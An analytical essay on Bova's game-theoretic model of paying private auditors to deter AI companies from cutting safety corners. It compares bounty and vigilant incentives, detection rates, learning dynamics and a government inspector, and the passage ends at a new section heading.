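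Improving detection lowers the top of the dilemma zone more when the detection rate is already high. With the same speed advantage and slowdown, a detection rate of 0.2 lowers the top from 0.78 to 0.70, a rate of 0.4 lowers it to 0.59, and a rate of 0.6 lowers it to 0.35. At 0.8, the auditor would deter even companies whose shortcuts carried no risk, which counts as overregulation in the model.

In Bova's example, where the disaster risk is 0.6, an auditor needs to detect only about 38% of unsafe companies to make cutting corners not worth the risk. Adding a safety cost of 1 per round, as Bova does, raises the required detection rate only to about 40%.

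A government usually won't know the disaster risk or the speed advantage, so it may want a detection rate that works for any combination of the two. The ideal rate would deter unsafe companies throughout the dilemma zone and leave them alone below it. Setting the right-hand side of the formula to 1 gives:

p_h² ÷ 2 + 2p_h ÷ (1 + φ) − 1 = 0

The speed advantage and the disaster risk both drop out, and only the slowdown is left.

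| Consequence for a company the auditor catches | Detection rate that removes the dilemma zone | Detection rate that is enough in Bova's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped completely (φ = 0) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Slowed to half the safe speed (φ = 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Slowed to the safe speed (φ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The middle figure of 0.61 agrees with Bova, who reports that a rate of around 0.6 fits best. The other figures depend somewhat on the simplification about catching both companies. Bova's table lists a payoff for that case, although a footnote sets it to zero. Including the payoff would raise the rates in the middle column to about 0.65 for φ = 0.5 and 0.83 for φ = 1.

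### Trading detection against slowdown

Harsher consequences can make up for weaker detection. An auditor that finds fewer than half of unsafe companies can remove the dilemma zone if the ones it finds are then stopped completely by the government. If the government only makes them go at the safe speed, the auditor has to find nearly three-quarters. Finding dangerous faults in new AI systems is hard, and a government may be able to strengthen its penalties sooner than auditors can improve their tests.

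Tsebelis's result that heavier penalties leave cheating unchanged does not apply here because these calculations hold the auditor's quality fixed. When auditors can choose their quality, their pay matters again.

Governments are also limited in how harshly they can punish a company. Bova considers a complete stop implausible in most cases, because governments have found it very difficult to exclude powerful companies from their established markets. Microsoft, for example, still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. Slowing a company to half the safe speed is meant as a compromise. A government might do this by making the company revisit past safety requirements and pass extra security checks. Bova would still keep a complete stop available for truly reckless behaviour.

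Even the mildest consequence can work if detection is good enough. At φ = 1, a company that the auditor catches loses its speed advantage, but it has the same chance of beating a safe rival as if it had been safe from the start. Such a rule would probably be easier to defend in court than a shutdown, though it requires a much better auditor.

The formulas leave out the timing of the audit. They treat a company as either caught or not caught for the whole race, so a caught company is slowed from start to finish. A real auditor might find the problem when the company has nearly finished, and halving its speed for the last few weeks would barely delay it. For audits to have the effect shown in the table, auditors would need access early in development, or the government would need to impose a longer delay on companies caught late.

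### Deterrence without catches

In Bova's example, the companies that do best are conditional ones, which are safe only when they see that their auditor is high-quality. If every company behaves this way, the high-quality auditor never catches anyone, because none of the companies it audits cuts corners. They stay safe only because the auditor would have a 0.6 chance of catching them if they did. Given that risk, each company expects 44 from cutting corners and 50 from being safe.

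## Paying for catches or paying unless something was missed

A government that pays only for catches will pay nothing to an auditor that deters every company from unsafe behaviour. Bova compares this kind of payment with one that rewards deterrence. Under a bounty incentive, the government pays the auditor an amount g for each unsafe company the auditor catches. Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays g for every company audited, and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

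With bounties, the government needs to know only what the auditor caught. With vigilant incentives, it also has to learn what the auditor missed, so it must watch for AI incidents itself. In the model, the government discovers every miss.

Bova wrote the 2023 preprint to test a proposal for regulatory markets, so it calls the auditors "private regulators". The journal version calls them auditors and renames the bounty an "adversarial incentive", but the two payment rules are the same. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies have to hire a licensed private firm to show that they meet the targets. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out a recent version of the proposal. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate.

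### What each rule pays

Companies in the model are always safe, always unsafe, or conditional (safe only when the auditor is high-quality). The table shows what an auditor earns per company after costs, using Bova's main values: a cost gap of 1, g = 1.2, and detection rates of 0.6 and 0.

| Companies | High-quality auditor, bounty | Low-quality auditor, bounty | High-quality auditor, vigilant | Low-quality auditor, vigilant |
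| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under bounties, a high-quality auditor earns money only from companies that are always unsafe. It catches 60% of them, so it earns an average of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 per audit of such a company and, after its cost of 1, loses 0.28. Conditional companies behave safely when it audits them, so it loses the full 1 on each of those audits.

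Under vigilant incentives, the same auditor keeps the full 1.2 from conditional companies and ends up with 0.2. These companies behave unsafely under a low-quality auditor, which misses all of them and has to return the money.

The −0.57 comes from 1.2 × 0.6² − 1. Bova doesn't explain why the detection rate is squared. The likely reason is that companies race in pairs, and the auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time. Bova also writes elsewhere in the paper that the government won't pay auditors who neither deter unsafe companies nor "catch them all", which supports this reading.

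The high-quality auditor comes out ahead in only one of the table's six comparisons, the one where companies are conditional and the payment is vigilant. The case for vigilant incentives at this level of pay therefore depends on how many companies are conditional.

### Reasoning backwards

In the running race example, companies do best by being conditional. An auditor that foresees this compares the two entries in the bottom row of the table. Under bounties, it chooses between −1 and 0, and a larger bounty makes no difference because a high-quality auditor has nobody to catch.

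If low-quality auditors can find at least some faults, a larger bounty makes matters worse by widening their earnings advantage over high-quality auditors. Suppose low-quality auditors catch one in five companies that cut corners. That rate is too low to deter companies, so these auditors still collect bounties and earn 0.24 per company. Companies don't cut corners when a high-quality auditor is checking, so that auditor catches none and loses 1. Raising the bounty to 5 increases the low-quality auditor's earnings to 1 and leaves the high-quality auditor's loss unchanged.

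Under vigilant incentives, the high-quality auditor earns g minus the cost gap. The low-quality auditor keeps its payment only when it happens to catch both unsafe companies, so it expects g × p_l². Quality pays when:

g is above cost gap ÷ (1 − p_l²)

If low-quality auditors catch no unsafe companies (p_l = 0), the payment only has to exceed the cost gap of 1, and Bova sets it at 1.2 to speed up the learning described below. The minimum rises to 1.10 if low-quality auditors catch 30% of unsafe companies, and to 1.33 if they catch half. A payment of 1.2 works as long as they catch fewer than about 41%. If the government judged the auditor on each company separately, p_l would replace p_l² and that limit would fall to 17%.

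The minimum payment doesn't depend on how good the high-quality auditor is, as long as its detection rate is high enough to deter companies from being unsafe. Once companies are safe, the auditor has nothing to miss.

### How auditors and companies learn

Backward reasoning assumes that everyone works out everyone else's response in advance. Bova thinks companies and auditors are more likely to adjust as they go, because companies don't know what a new technology is worth and auditors don't know how hard it will be to evaluate. The model therefore also lets 50 auditors and 50 companies learn by copying, as the companies in the original race did.

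Auditors copy only other auditors, and companies only other companies. A player who looks at a randomly chosen peer adopts the peer's strategy with this probability:

chance of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

β is the learning rate. When it is zero, players copy a peer with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs, and as it grows, the difference in payoffs influences them more. If β is 4, an auditor has a 0.69 probability of copying a peer who earns 0.2 more, and a 0.98 probability of copying one who earns 1 more. It also sometimes copies a peer who earns less.

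Bova assumes that players try new strategies at random so rarely that each one either spreads to its whole population or dies out before the next appears. Almost all the time, therefore, all auditors have the same quality and all companies follow the same strategy. With two kinds of auditor and three kinds of company, there are six possible states, and the system moves from one to another whenever a new strategy spreads to its whole population.

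The chance of a takeover depends on the newcomer's payoff at every stage of its spread. In a population of N players:

takeover chance = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(−βD_j) for j from 1 to N − 1)

Here D_j adds up the newcomer strategy's advantage in payoff when one player uses it, when two do, and so on up to j. An auditor's pay in this model doesn't depend on what other auditors do, so its advantage is a constant d, and the formula shrinks to one that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, give for this case:

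takeover chance = (1 − e^(−βd)) ÷ (1 − e^(−βdN))

With 50 auditors and β = 4, a newcomer that earns 0.2 more than the rest takes over just over 55% of the time, and one that earns 1 more does so 98% of the time. A newcomer that earns the same as the rest has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over, by luck alone. One that earns 0.2 less has practically no chance, because it could take over only through a long series of unlikely copying decisions.

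### The sign in the takeover formula

In Bova's preprint, the general formula has a plus sign in the exponent, and the advantage is A's payoff minus B's. If A is the newcomer, the plus sign means a strategy is less likely to spread the more it earns. Traulsen and colleagues use a minus sign.

The printed version is correct if A is the strategy already in place and B is the newcomer. The preprint doesn't specify which is which, and its later notation for moves between states is consistent with that reading. But the journal version defines A as the newcomer, as does *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a later model of users, AI creators and regulators that uses the same learning method. Under that definition, the sign has to be minus.

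The simulations almost certainly used the correct sign. If the sign had been reversed, a low-quality newcomer would displace high-quality auditors under vigilant incentives when companies are conditional, but the paper reports the opposite.

### Which learning rate auditors have

The learning rate needs more care. Bova gives it as 0.02, chosen so that a player has at least a 90% chance of copying a strategy that pays one standard deviation more (a measure of how widely the payoffs are spread). A rate of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 110. That is reasonable for companies racing for a prize worth 100 per round, but all the auditors' payoffs in the table lie between −1 and 1.2.

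If auditors learned at a rate of 0.02, their pay would barely affect their behavior. A high-quality newcomer losing 1 per company would still take over in 1.2% of cases, compared with 2% for one that lost nothing, and auditors would often become high-quality even under bounties. The paper reports that none do. According to an appendix to the journal version, auditors and companies each have their own rate, which resolves the discrepancy. For payoffs like those in the table, the 90% rule gives auditors a rate of roughly 4, which the calculations below use. Any rate between 2 and 10 gives nearly the same results.

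Bova also tried other values. When players copied more randomly, behaviour was less stable and auditing worked less well. Vigilant incentives worked better when players responded more sharply to payoffs.

### How much time the system spends in each state

The takeover chances determine the long-run share of time the system spends in each state. These shares settle where the system enters each state as often as it leaves, so a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave has a large share.

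Companies' takeover chances come from the race payoffs, calculated with the corrections to Bova's formulas described earlier. If auditors are high-quality and companies are always unsafe, a safe or conditional newcomer takes over about 32% of the time. If auditors are low-quality and companies are always safe, an unsafe or conditional newcomer takes over about 22% of the time. The reverse takeovers almost never happen. If two strategies lead to the same behaviour, one can replace the other only by luck, with the 2% chance mentioned above.

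Putting these together for the running example, with a disaster risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, gives these shares, rounded to whole numbers:

| Auditors | Companies | Behaviour | Share of time, bounty of 1.2 | Share of time, vigilant payment of 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality | Always safe | Safe | 0% | 1% |
| High-quality | Always unsafe | Unsafe | 0% | 0% |
| High-quality | Conditional | Safe | 0% | 61% |
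| Low-quality | Always safe | Safe | 0% | 3% |
| Low-quality | Always unsafe | Unsafe | 50% | 32% |
| Low-quality | Conditional | Unsafe | 50% | 2% |

### The path under bounties

Suppose auditors are paid by the catch, all of them are high-quality, and every company cuts corners. Even then, a bounty of 1.2 doesn't quite cover the auditors' costs, so some give up. If they persist for a while and companies respond by becoming safe, the auditors catch nobody and lose 1 on every company they audit. A low-quality newcomer loses nothing, so the others soon copy it.

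How soon companies start cutting corners depends on why they were safe. Conditional companies go back to it as soon as they see that the auditors have stopped looking. Companies that are always safe take longer, but eventually one of them tries cutting corners and wins its races, and others copy it.

Either way, the market ends up with low-quality auditors and unsafe companies, and stays there. A high-quality newcomer would lose 0.28 per company if the companies are always unsafe and 1 if they are conditional, so other auditors don't copy it. The companies drift at random between always unsafe and conditional, because the two behave the same when all the auditors are low-quality.

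Bova compares these auditors to the credit rating agencies that failed to notice new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. Auditors of frontier AI have another reason to keep investing, because each new capability may need new tests. An auditor that stopped improving after deterring last year's shortcuts would still issue reports, which might falsely reassure the public.

### The path under vigilant incentives

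A vigilant payment changes one step of this path, which is enough to keep most auditors high-quality most of the time. When auditors are low-quality and companies are conditional, a high-quality newcomer now earns 0.2 while its peers return their payments and earn nothing, so it has a 55% chance of taking over. The companies see the improvement and become safe, and the auditors keep their money because they have missed nothing. This state lasts a long time because any new low-quality auditor would face unsafe companies and lose its payment.

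It doesn't last forever. When all auditors are high-quality, conditional and always-safe companies behave identically and earn the same, so always-safe companies eventually replace all the conditional ones by chance.

The auditors' incentives have now reversed, though nobody can see any change. When companies are safe regardless, an auditor who doesn't look still misses nothing and keeps the full 1.2, while one who has paid for good tools keeps only 0.2. Soon the whole market is low-quality. The auditors are just doing what pays best, though Bova describes this as complacency. Companies then discover that they can cut corners without being caught.

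If the companies that discover this are conditional, the market recovers quickly, because a high-quality newcomer can again earn more than its peers. If they are always unsafe, a high-quality auditor would catch both companies in a race only 36% of the time and would lose 0.57 on average, so no auditor invests in quality. The market then cannot recover until conditional companies take over by chance, since they have no advantage that would help them spread.

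The system therefore cycles. In the recalculation above, auditors are high-quality about 63% of the time and companies are unsafe about 35% of the time, compared with all of the time under bounties. This agrees with Bova's account, in which many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone invest in quality. The scheme is a large improvement on bounties, but a government that adopted it should still expect long periods in which its auditors have stopped looking. These periods begin when companies have been behaving well and officials are least likely to suspect a lapse.

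### Whether a larger bounty would work

Bova shows results for bounties only at g = 1.2, which is too small to cover a high-quality auditor's costs even if every company cheats. A sceptic could fairly object that no auditor would invest for such a small reward, and that we can learn little about bounties in general from the comparison.

Bova acknowledges that vigilant incentives cost more, but claims that the government "cannot reduce risk by increasing" its spending on bounties, because bounties don't change how companies behave. This argument is incomplete because it applies a result obtained with a small bounty to large ones.

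As in the inspection game, a bounty above 1.67 would make high-quality auditing profitable against companies that are always unsafe. With a bounty of 2, a high-quality auditor would earn 0.2 from each such company. The market could then leave the state in which auditors are low-quality and companies are always unsafe. Under a bounty of 1.2, it spends half its time in that state.

When a large bounty leads auditors to invest, companies become safe, and auditors stop investing again because there is little left to catch. The system eventually settles into a state with low-quality auditors and conditional companies. A large bounty doesn't help there any more than a small one, because conditional companies become safe whenever an auditor improves, leaving nothing to catch. With a bounty of 2, the same calculation as before puts the system in that state about 88% of the time, and companies are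 safe only about 5% of the time.

Spending much more on bounties hardly helps. Under the vigilant payment of 1.2, the government pays about 0.79 per company on average over the whole cycle. Auditors collect so few bounties that each would have to be worth about 37 for the average cost to be as high, and companies would still be safe only about 5% of the time, assuming auditors kept learning at the same rate.

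Bova's claim therefore holds for bounties above 1.67, but because of conditional companies, not because bounties can't pay for quality. If companies could only be always safe or always unsafe, a bounty of 2 would keep them safe slightly more than half the time and a bounty of 1.2 would never keep them safe for long, so the size of the bounty would matter a great deal. That is closer to the inspection game, where companies can't see the auditor's effort and larger bounties reduce cheating. Without conditional companies, a vigilant payment of 1.2 would also fail, since the low-quality auditor earns more whenever companies don't respond to quality.

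### Whether a larger vigilant payment would work

An appendix to the journal version raises the vigilant payment to 2. Bova reports that auditors then invest in quality even when companies are unsafe, and that this leads to more high-quality audits and less unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

The payoff table contradicts the appendix's statement that the auditor would invest. With the squared detection rate, a high-quality auditor facing unsafe companies would earn 2 × 0.36 − 1 = −0.28, less than the low-quality auditor's 0. Investing would pay off only if the payment exceeded 2.78. With the unsquared rate, the auditor would earn 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and would invest. It seems more likely that the simulation used the unsquared rate than that the appendix describes the result wrongly.

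At a payment of 1.2 this makes little difference, because the auditor loses money on unsafe companies with or without the square. At 2 it matters a lot:

| Vigilant payment | How the auditor keeps it | Auditors are high-quality | Companies are unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | Catches both companies | 63% of the time | 35% of the time |
| 2 | Catches both companies | 64% of the time | 33% of the time |
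| 2 | Judged on each company separately | 92% of the time | 5% of the time |

If the table in the paper is right, a government that raised the payment from 1.2 to 2 would get almost nothing for the extra money under a rule that takes away the auditor's whole payment for a single miss. If the auditor answers for each company separately, the same increase nearly eliminates unsafe development in the example. The stricter rule performs worse because an auditor that expects to lose its whole payment has little reason to start looking in a market where most companies cheat.

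(The appendix illustrates the larger payment with a disaster risk of 0.8 and a speed advantage of 1.5. That is just outside the dilemma zone, in the region where companies tend to be safe even without an auditor, so it is not the best example of what more money would do inside it.)

Bova gives a reason to keep the payment low. When g is only slightly above the cost gap, auditors stop investing in markets where they can't deter unsafe companies. In many of these markets, the risk is low, the speed advantage is high, and slowing companies down counts as overregulation in the model. A larger payment keeps high-quality auditors working there too. Averaged over a wide range of risks and speeds, total welfare in the model jumps once g passes 1 and falls again when g becomes too large.

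To show the value of this failsafe, Bova replaces the auditors with a government inspector who has the same detection rate and never cuts back. The inspector deters every unsafe company in the dilemma zone, which the auditors fail to do. Outside the zone, the inspector keeps slowing companies whose risks are worth taking under the model's assumptions, and welfare falls sharply. But welfare here is again mainly the companies' own payoffs. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early, overregulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments become justifiable. A government worried about catastrophes would probably need to count such harm.

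### Mixing the two rules

Bova divided a fixed incentive of 1.2 between the two rules to test whether paying partly in bounties would combine their advantages. With 10% in bounties, the scheme still worked but reduced risk slightly less, and with 20%, auditing broke down completely.

The collapse is sudden because the auditor does better not to invest once more than one-sixth of its pay, about 17%, goes to bounties. It isn't evidence that small bounties are harmful. Against conditional companies, a high-quality auditor never earns a bounty, so only the vigilant part of its pay counts. If 10% goes to bounties, the vigilant part is 1.08, which is 0.08 more than the cost gap of 1. If 20% does, the vigilant part is 0.96, which is less than the cost gap.

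A larger budget would raise that threshold. With a total incentive of 1.5, the government could put 20% into bounties and still keep a vigilant payment of 1.2. The experiment therefore shows that money spent on bounties can't also support deterrence, which matters if the budget is tight.

Adding a bounty to the vigilant payment could help. Suppose the government pays a vigilant incentive of 1.2 plus a bounty of 1.2 per catch. The bounty changes nothing for auditors of conditional companies. But against companies that are always unsafe, a high-quality auditor now earns 0.43 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.15 instead of losing money, so the market no longer gets stuck with always-unsafe companies. The same method as before shows that companies are unsafe only about 6% of the time. With a pure vigilant payment of 2.4, they would be unsafe about a third of the time, if auditors have to catch both companies to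 keep the payment.

This contradicts Bova's conclusion that mixing "only weakens" vigilant incentives, but it depends on two doubtful features of the model. If the government judged auditors on each company separately, a larger vigilant payment would have the same effect without any bounty. The model also leaves out false accusations, which any bounty encourages, especially when companies behave well and there are few genuine catches to report.

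Bova shares this worry and adds that bounties would set auditors and companies against each other. Many people who want AI to be safer work inside AI companies, and hostility would make it harder to agree with them about the risks. The point has some force, since auditors of frontier models depend on the company's staff to explain what the auditors are looking at. But a company that an auditor catches and the government slows down will resent it under either rule, so the problem is less specific to bounties than the name "adversarial incentive" suggests.

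A government can also create bounties unintentionally. Bova's example is a reputation system that rates auditors highly for exposing unsafe behaviour, if those ratings help them win later work. Clients and journalists may reward auditors in the same way, since a dramatic finding is easier to admire than a long period without incident. Bova would prefer reputation systems that reward truthfulness.

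### Bug bounties are different

Many technology companies already run bug bounty programmes, in which they invite outside security researchers to look for weaknesses in their systems and pay for valid reports. OpenAI started one in 2023. Studies that Bova cites find that these programmes consistently turn up faults and cost about as much as a few extra software engineers.

Bug bounties succeed where the bounties in the model fail because the company also wants faults to be found. It sets up the programme itself and is generally not punished when somebody finds a fault, so it mainly loses the time needed for a repair. It has no reason to behave worse when the researchers watching are less skilled. More skilled researchers also tend to earn more, whereas in the model a high-quality auditor earns less than a low-quality one.

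Bova still doubts that bug bounties can replace audits. Bounties are good at finding particular weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but may miss problems that run through the design of an AI system. They also aren't meant to show that a company complies with a standard. A researcher who finds one serious flaw earns the reward and has no duty to examine the rest of the system.

The difference could disappear if a regulator fined or restricted companies based on what researchers found through their bug bounty programmes. Companies would then have the same reason to fear a skilled researcher as they have to fear a high-quality auditor in the model, and researchers' income would again depend on companies misbehaving where researchers could catch it. A company could also protect itself more simply, by offering smaller rewards or closing the programme.

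## Which assumptions the result depends on

Vigilant payments beat bounties in the running example because companies respond to an auditor's quality and the government finds out what the auditor missed. Bova assumes both, along with compulsory audits, truthful alarms and a market of 50 companies. An appendix to the journal version varies the market size and several other numbers, but not the remaining assumptions. The calculations below test both the numbers and the remaining assumptions, using the same method and learning rates as before.

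### Companies can see how good the auditor is

Suppose companies can't tell a high-quality auditor from a low-quality one. Each side then chooses without seeing the other's choice, as in the inspection game. Let x be the share of companies that cut corners, and suppose the government judges the auditor on each company separately. With a detection rate of 0.6, investing in quality changes an auditor's profit per company by:

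bounty: 0.6xg − 1

vigilant payment: [g(1 − 0.4x) − 1] − g(1 − x) = 0.6xg − 1

Vigilant payments have an advantage over bounties only if companies can see quality, because the two rules give the auditor exactly the same reason to invest. In the inspection game's starting case, a payment of 5 leaves a third of companies cheating under either rule. Out of 300 companies, auditors catch 20 cheats and miss 80, so the government pays 100 in bounties or 1,100 in vigilant payments, which is 11 times as much for the same behaviour.

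Real companies probably see some of it. Suppose a company judges its auditor correctly with probability q, and cuts corners whenever it thinks the auditor is low-quality. A high-quality auditor keeps its payment if the company judges it correctly, or if the company misjudges it and gets caught. A low-quality auditor keeps its payment only if the company misjudges it. Quality then pays when:

g × (1.4q − 0.4) is above 1

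Companies have to judge their auditors correctly at least 88% of the time if the payment is 1.2, but only 64% of the time if it is 2. A developer that hosts its auditors for months may well reach 88%, but one that trained its model before knowing who would audit it can't. A government that wants to use vigilant payments should therefore want companies to know how many staff an auditor has and how good its tools are.

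Companies should not know when the auditor will look. A company that learns the date can work safely during the audit and cut corners the rest of the time. If it does a tenth of the work safely, its speed advantage falls only from 1.5 to 1.43. In the running example, the audit no longer deters the company once this temporary good behaviour hides about 40% of the faults the auditor would otherwise have caught. Unannounced checks and auditors who stay on the premises make faults harder to hide this way.

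### Every company has to accept an audit

Bova assumes that the government can keep a company's AI system off the market unless an auditor has examined it. Suppose instead that only one of two racing companies has a high-quality auditor, and the other company cuts corners. The audited company earns nothing if it is safe, because its rival wins. If it also cuts corners, it has a 40% chance of escaping detection, in which case it earns 30 on average, so its expected payoff is 12. It does better by cutting corners, even though the same auditor would have kept both companies safe by auditing both.

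This is a serious problem for national rules. Bova acknowledges that the model no longer holds if countries set different requirements for their companies, and expects large economies to avoid enforcing commitments that put them behind their rivals. An agreement between governments could make the assumption hold again if each government believes the others will comply.

The model also assumes that auditors could earn nothing elsewhere. A high-quality auditor paid 1.2 per company keeps only 0.2 after costs. If it could earn 0.5 elsewhere, the payment would have to exceed 1.5 for it to take the work. People who can audit frontier models have well-paid alternatives, so the true minimum payment is probably well above the cost gap.

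### The government learns of misses, and alarms are true

If the government discovers only some of the misses, low-quality auditors keep the money for the rest. A payment of 1.2 then works only if the government discovers more than five-sixths of the misses, when each company is judged separately.

False alarms are a problem for vigilant payments as well as bounties, because of a loophole Bova doesn't discuss. An auditor that accuses every company never misses an unsafe one, so it keeps the full 1.2 without paying for quality, while an honest high-quality auditor keeps 0.2. Companies would then have no reason to be safe, since they would be accused either way.

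The government can close the loophole by also taking back the payment when an auditor makes a false accusation. False accusations should be easier to discover than misses because the accused company will supply the evidence. But somebody still has to decide who is right, and an auditor that risks losing its payment for either mistake may prefer vague reports that nobody can prove wrong.

### The size of the market and the cost of quality

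The next table shows how other changes affect the running example, with a vigilant payment of 1.2 throughout.

| Change to the model | Auditors are high-quality | Companies are unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% of the time | 35% of the time |
| 10 auditors instead of 50 | 63% | 35% |
| 10 companies instead of 50 | 47% | 48% |
| Low-quality auditors detect 30% of unsafe companies | 58% | 35% |
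| Cost gap of 0.5 | 64% | 33% |
| Cost gap of 0.4 | 87% | 10% |
| Cost gap of 1.3 | 0% | 100% |

The number of auditors doesn't affect the result, as Bova also found, because an auditor's pay doesn't depend on what other auditors do. Bova expects that this would change if auditors competed with each other, and that they would then invest less if there were only a few of them.

The number of companies matters because chance has more influence in a small group. One always-safe company has a 2% chance of taking over by luck among 50 conditional ones, but a 10% chance among ten. Auditors therefore become complacent sooner when there are only ten companies. Unsafe companies can also spread by luck in the smaller group even when auditors are high-quality, which almost never happens among 50. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the row with ten companies is closer to reality than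 Bova's main results. Still, companies are unsafe about half the time in that row, compared with all the time under bounties in the original example.

Giving low-quality auditors some ability to detect faults reduces the advantage of high-quality auditors, but it also makes companies less tempted to cut corners. If low-quality auditors detect 30% of unsafe companies, a high-quality newcomer earns only 0.09 more than its peers when companies are conditional, instead of 0.2, and its chance of taking over falls from 55% to 31%. At a detection rate of about 38% in this example, low-quality auditors would be enough to deter companies from cutting corners, so nobody would need to pay for better ones.

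According to Bova's appendix, the payment is more effective when the cost gap is smaller, and it fails if it is smaller than the gap. In the table, most of the improvement occurs as the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When the gap is below about 0.43, a high-quality auditor makes a profit even if every company is unsafe, so the market no longer stays in a state where auditors are bad and companies are unsafe. A government could narrow the gap by lending auditors computers or giving them legal access to developers' records, which may be cheaper than paying more per audit.

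Bova also suggests that a very large gap might be easier to deal with. If good audits need expensive equipment and many specialists, the government may be able to see which auditors have them and pay those auditors directly. This would only partly replace the vigilant payment, because an auditor with expensive equipment can still do careless work.

### How large the payment should be

Total welfare in the model jumps when the payment passes 1 because high-quality auditing then becomes more profitable than low-quality auditing in a market of conditional companies. At a payment of 0.9, a high-quality newcomer among low-quality auditors has practically no chance of taking over. The chance is 2% at exactly 1, 33% at 1.1 and 55% at 1.2. A government that slightly underestimates the cost gap would therefore spend money with almost no gain in welfare.

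Overestimating it can lead to overregulation. Bova gives the example of a large language model such as GPT-4. Companies might cause a disaster by letting such models spread misinformation, perhaps with a probability of 50%. But it is hard to imagine AI developing as fast as it has if companies had waited until their models stopped making things up, so Bova supposes that skipping this precaution lets a company develop AI four times as fast.

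With a speed advantage of 4, the dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.75 to one of 0.92, so a risk of 0.5 falls below it. These are the payoffs, with the usual detection rate of 0.6 and a slowdown to half the safe speed:

| Company | Rival | Low-quality auditor | High-quality auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 50 | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 200 | 100 |
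| Unsafe | Unsafe | 100 | 64 |

Two unsafe companies earn 200 between them, twice as much as two safe ones. A high-quality auditor doesn't make them safe, since being unsafe still earns a company more whether its rival is safe or unsafe. The auditor only reduces their combined earnings to 128, and this loss counts as overregulation in the model. With a payment of 1.2, auditors lose money on such companies and stop investing, but with a payment above 2.78, or above 1.67 if the government judges each company separately, they make a profit and keep investing.

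The illustration depends heavily on the speed advantage, which nobody has measured. At a risk of 50%, the case moves into the dilemma zone if skipping safety makes a company less than twice as fast. Bova adds that if risk tends to rise with speed, as many people believe, more of the plausible cases fall inside the zone. Others argue that safety work is better targeted when a new capability is close. If so, getting there faster may not be more dangerous.

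If a government decides to keep payments low, Bova suggests combining them with voluntary safety agreements, under which companies promise to follow safety rules and accept punishment if they break them. Auditors would make these promises more credible by catching companies that broke them. But companies only have reason to agree to rules that benefit them, so such agreements can't replace government targets when other people bear the harm.

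### When other people bear the harm

The conclusion about the language model example is based only on the two companies' earnings. An unsafe winner earns 400 per round if it avoids disaster. If a disaster costs outsiders 200, the expected damage is 100 per round, which cancels the companies' gain from taking the risk. If the damage is any greater, society would prefer safe companies. A disaster serious enough to justify auditors could easily cost outsiders more than 200.

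Bova changes the calculation in two ways. The first makes the risk collective, so that a disaster ruins every company, perhaps because it provokes a government backlash. The second adds harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having the technology as soon as possible. The table shows roughly how each change moves the bottom of the dilemma zone. The table assumes that collective disasters strike the two companies' projects independently, and that the harm to outsiders occurs whenever both companies are unsafe.

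| Who bears the harm | Bottom of the zone, speed advantage 1.5 | Bottom of the zone, speed advantage 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the company that caused the disaster | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Both companies | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| The company that caused it, plus outsiders (20%) | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Collective risk puts the language model exactly on the boundary. Harm to outsiders leaves it just below the boundary, and the two together put it well inside the zone. (The public also gains from getting useful technology sooner. Counting more of that gain would move the boundary back up.)

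Collective risk also makes companies easier to deter, because each now suffers from the other's disasters. In the running example, two unsafe companies with a low-quality auditor would each expect a payoff of 12 instead of 30. Harm to outsiders gives society a stronger reason to want safety, but it doesn't change the companies' own incentives. To deter them in the language model example, an auditor would need a detection rate of about 0.8, and paying the auditor more doesn't help if no one knows how to detect that many faults.

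### Paid auditors compared with a government inspector

In the preprint, Bova claims that a market of paid private regulators works much better than direct government regulation when a technology's risk is uncertain. Bova argues that governments usually can't tell how dangerous a technology is until it is too established to control, so they need a scheme that does reasonably well whether the risk turns out to be high or low. Paid auditors audit less where they can't deter companies, while the government inspector in Bova's comparison never cuts back.

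The companies' combined payoffs in the two examples show how much this matters:

| | Running example (risk 0.6, speed advantage 1.5) | Language model (risk 0.5, speed advantage 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors on a vigilant payment of 1.2 | 86 | 196 |
| Inspector who never cuts back | 100 | 128 |

The inspector gains 14 in the running example by keeping companies safe all the time, but loses 68 in the language model example by slowing them down needlessly. A government that doesn't know which market it faces should therefore prefer the paid auditors unless it thinks the running example is more than about five times as likely as the language model example.

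However, the comparison is unfair to the inspector because only the auditors can cut back. A government could tell its inspectors to withdraw from any market where companies keep cutting corners despite inspections. The inspectors would need to know only their own results, not the disaster risk or the speed advantage. Society would then gain about 100 in the first market and nearly 200 in the second, which is more than with paid auditors in one market and about the same in the other. Bova's result supports adjusting effort to results, but provides little evidence about whether private firms or officials should do the inspecting.

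There is still a practical argument for private auditors. They leave when they stop making money, without anyone having to admit failure, whereas public agencies are often slow to close their own programmes. But auditors leave because they can't deter the companies, whether or not the companies are dangerous. If a disaster would badly hurt outsiders, a market where nobody can deter unsafe companies needs better tests or harsher penalties, and auditors who leave no longer catch the few unsafe companies they used to.

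The comparison also omits each system's running costs. Bova describes auditors and government regulation as complements, since vigilant payments depend on the government's own monitoring. A government with the expertise to do that monitoring has already paid for much of what an inspectorate would need.

### When users judge the regulators

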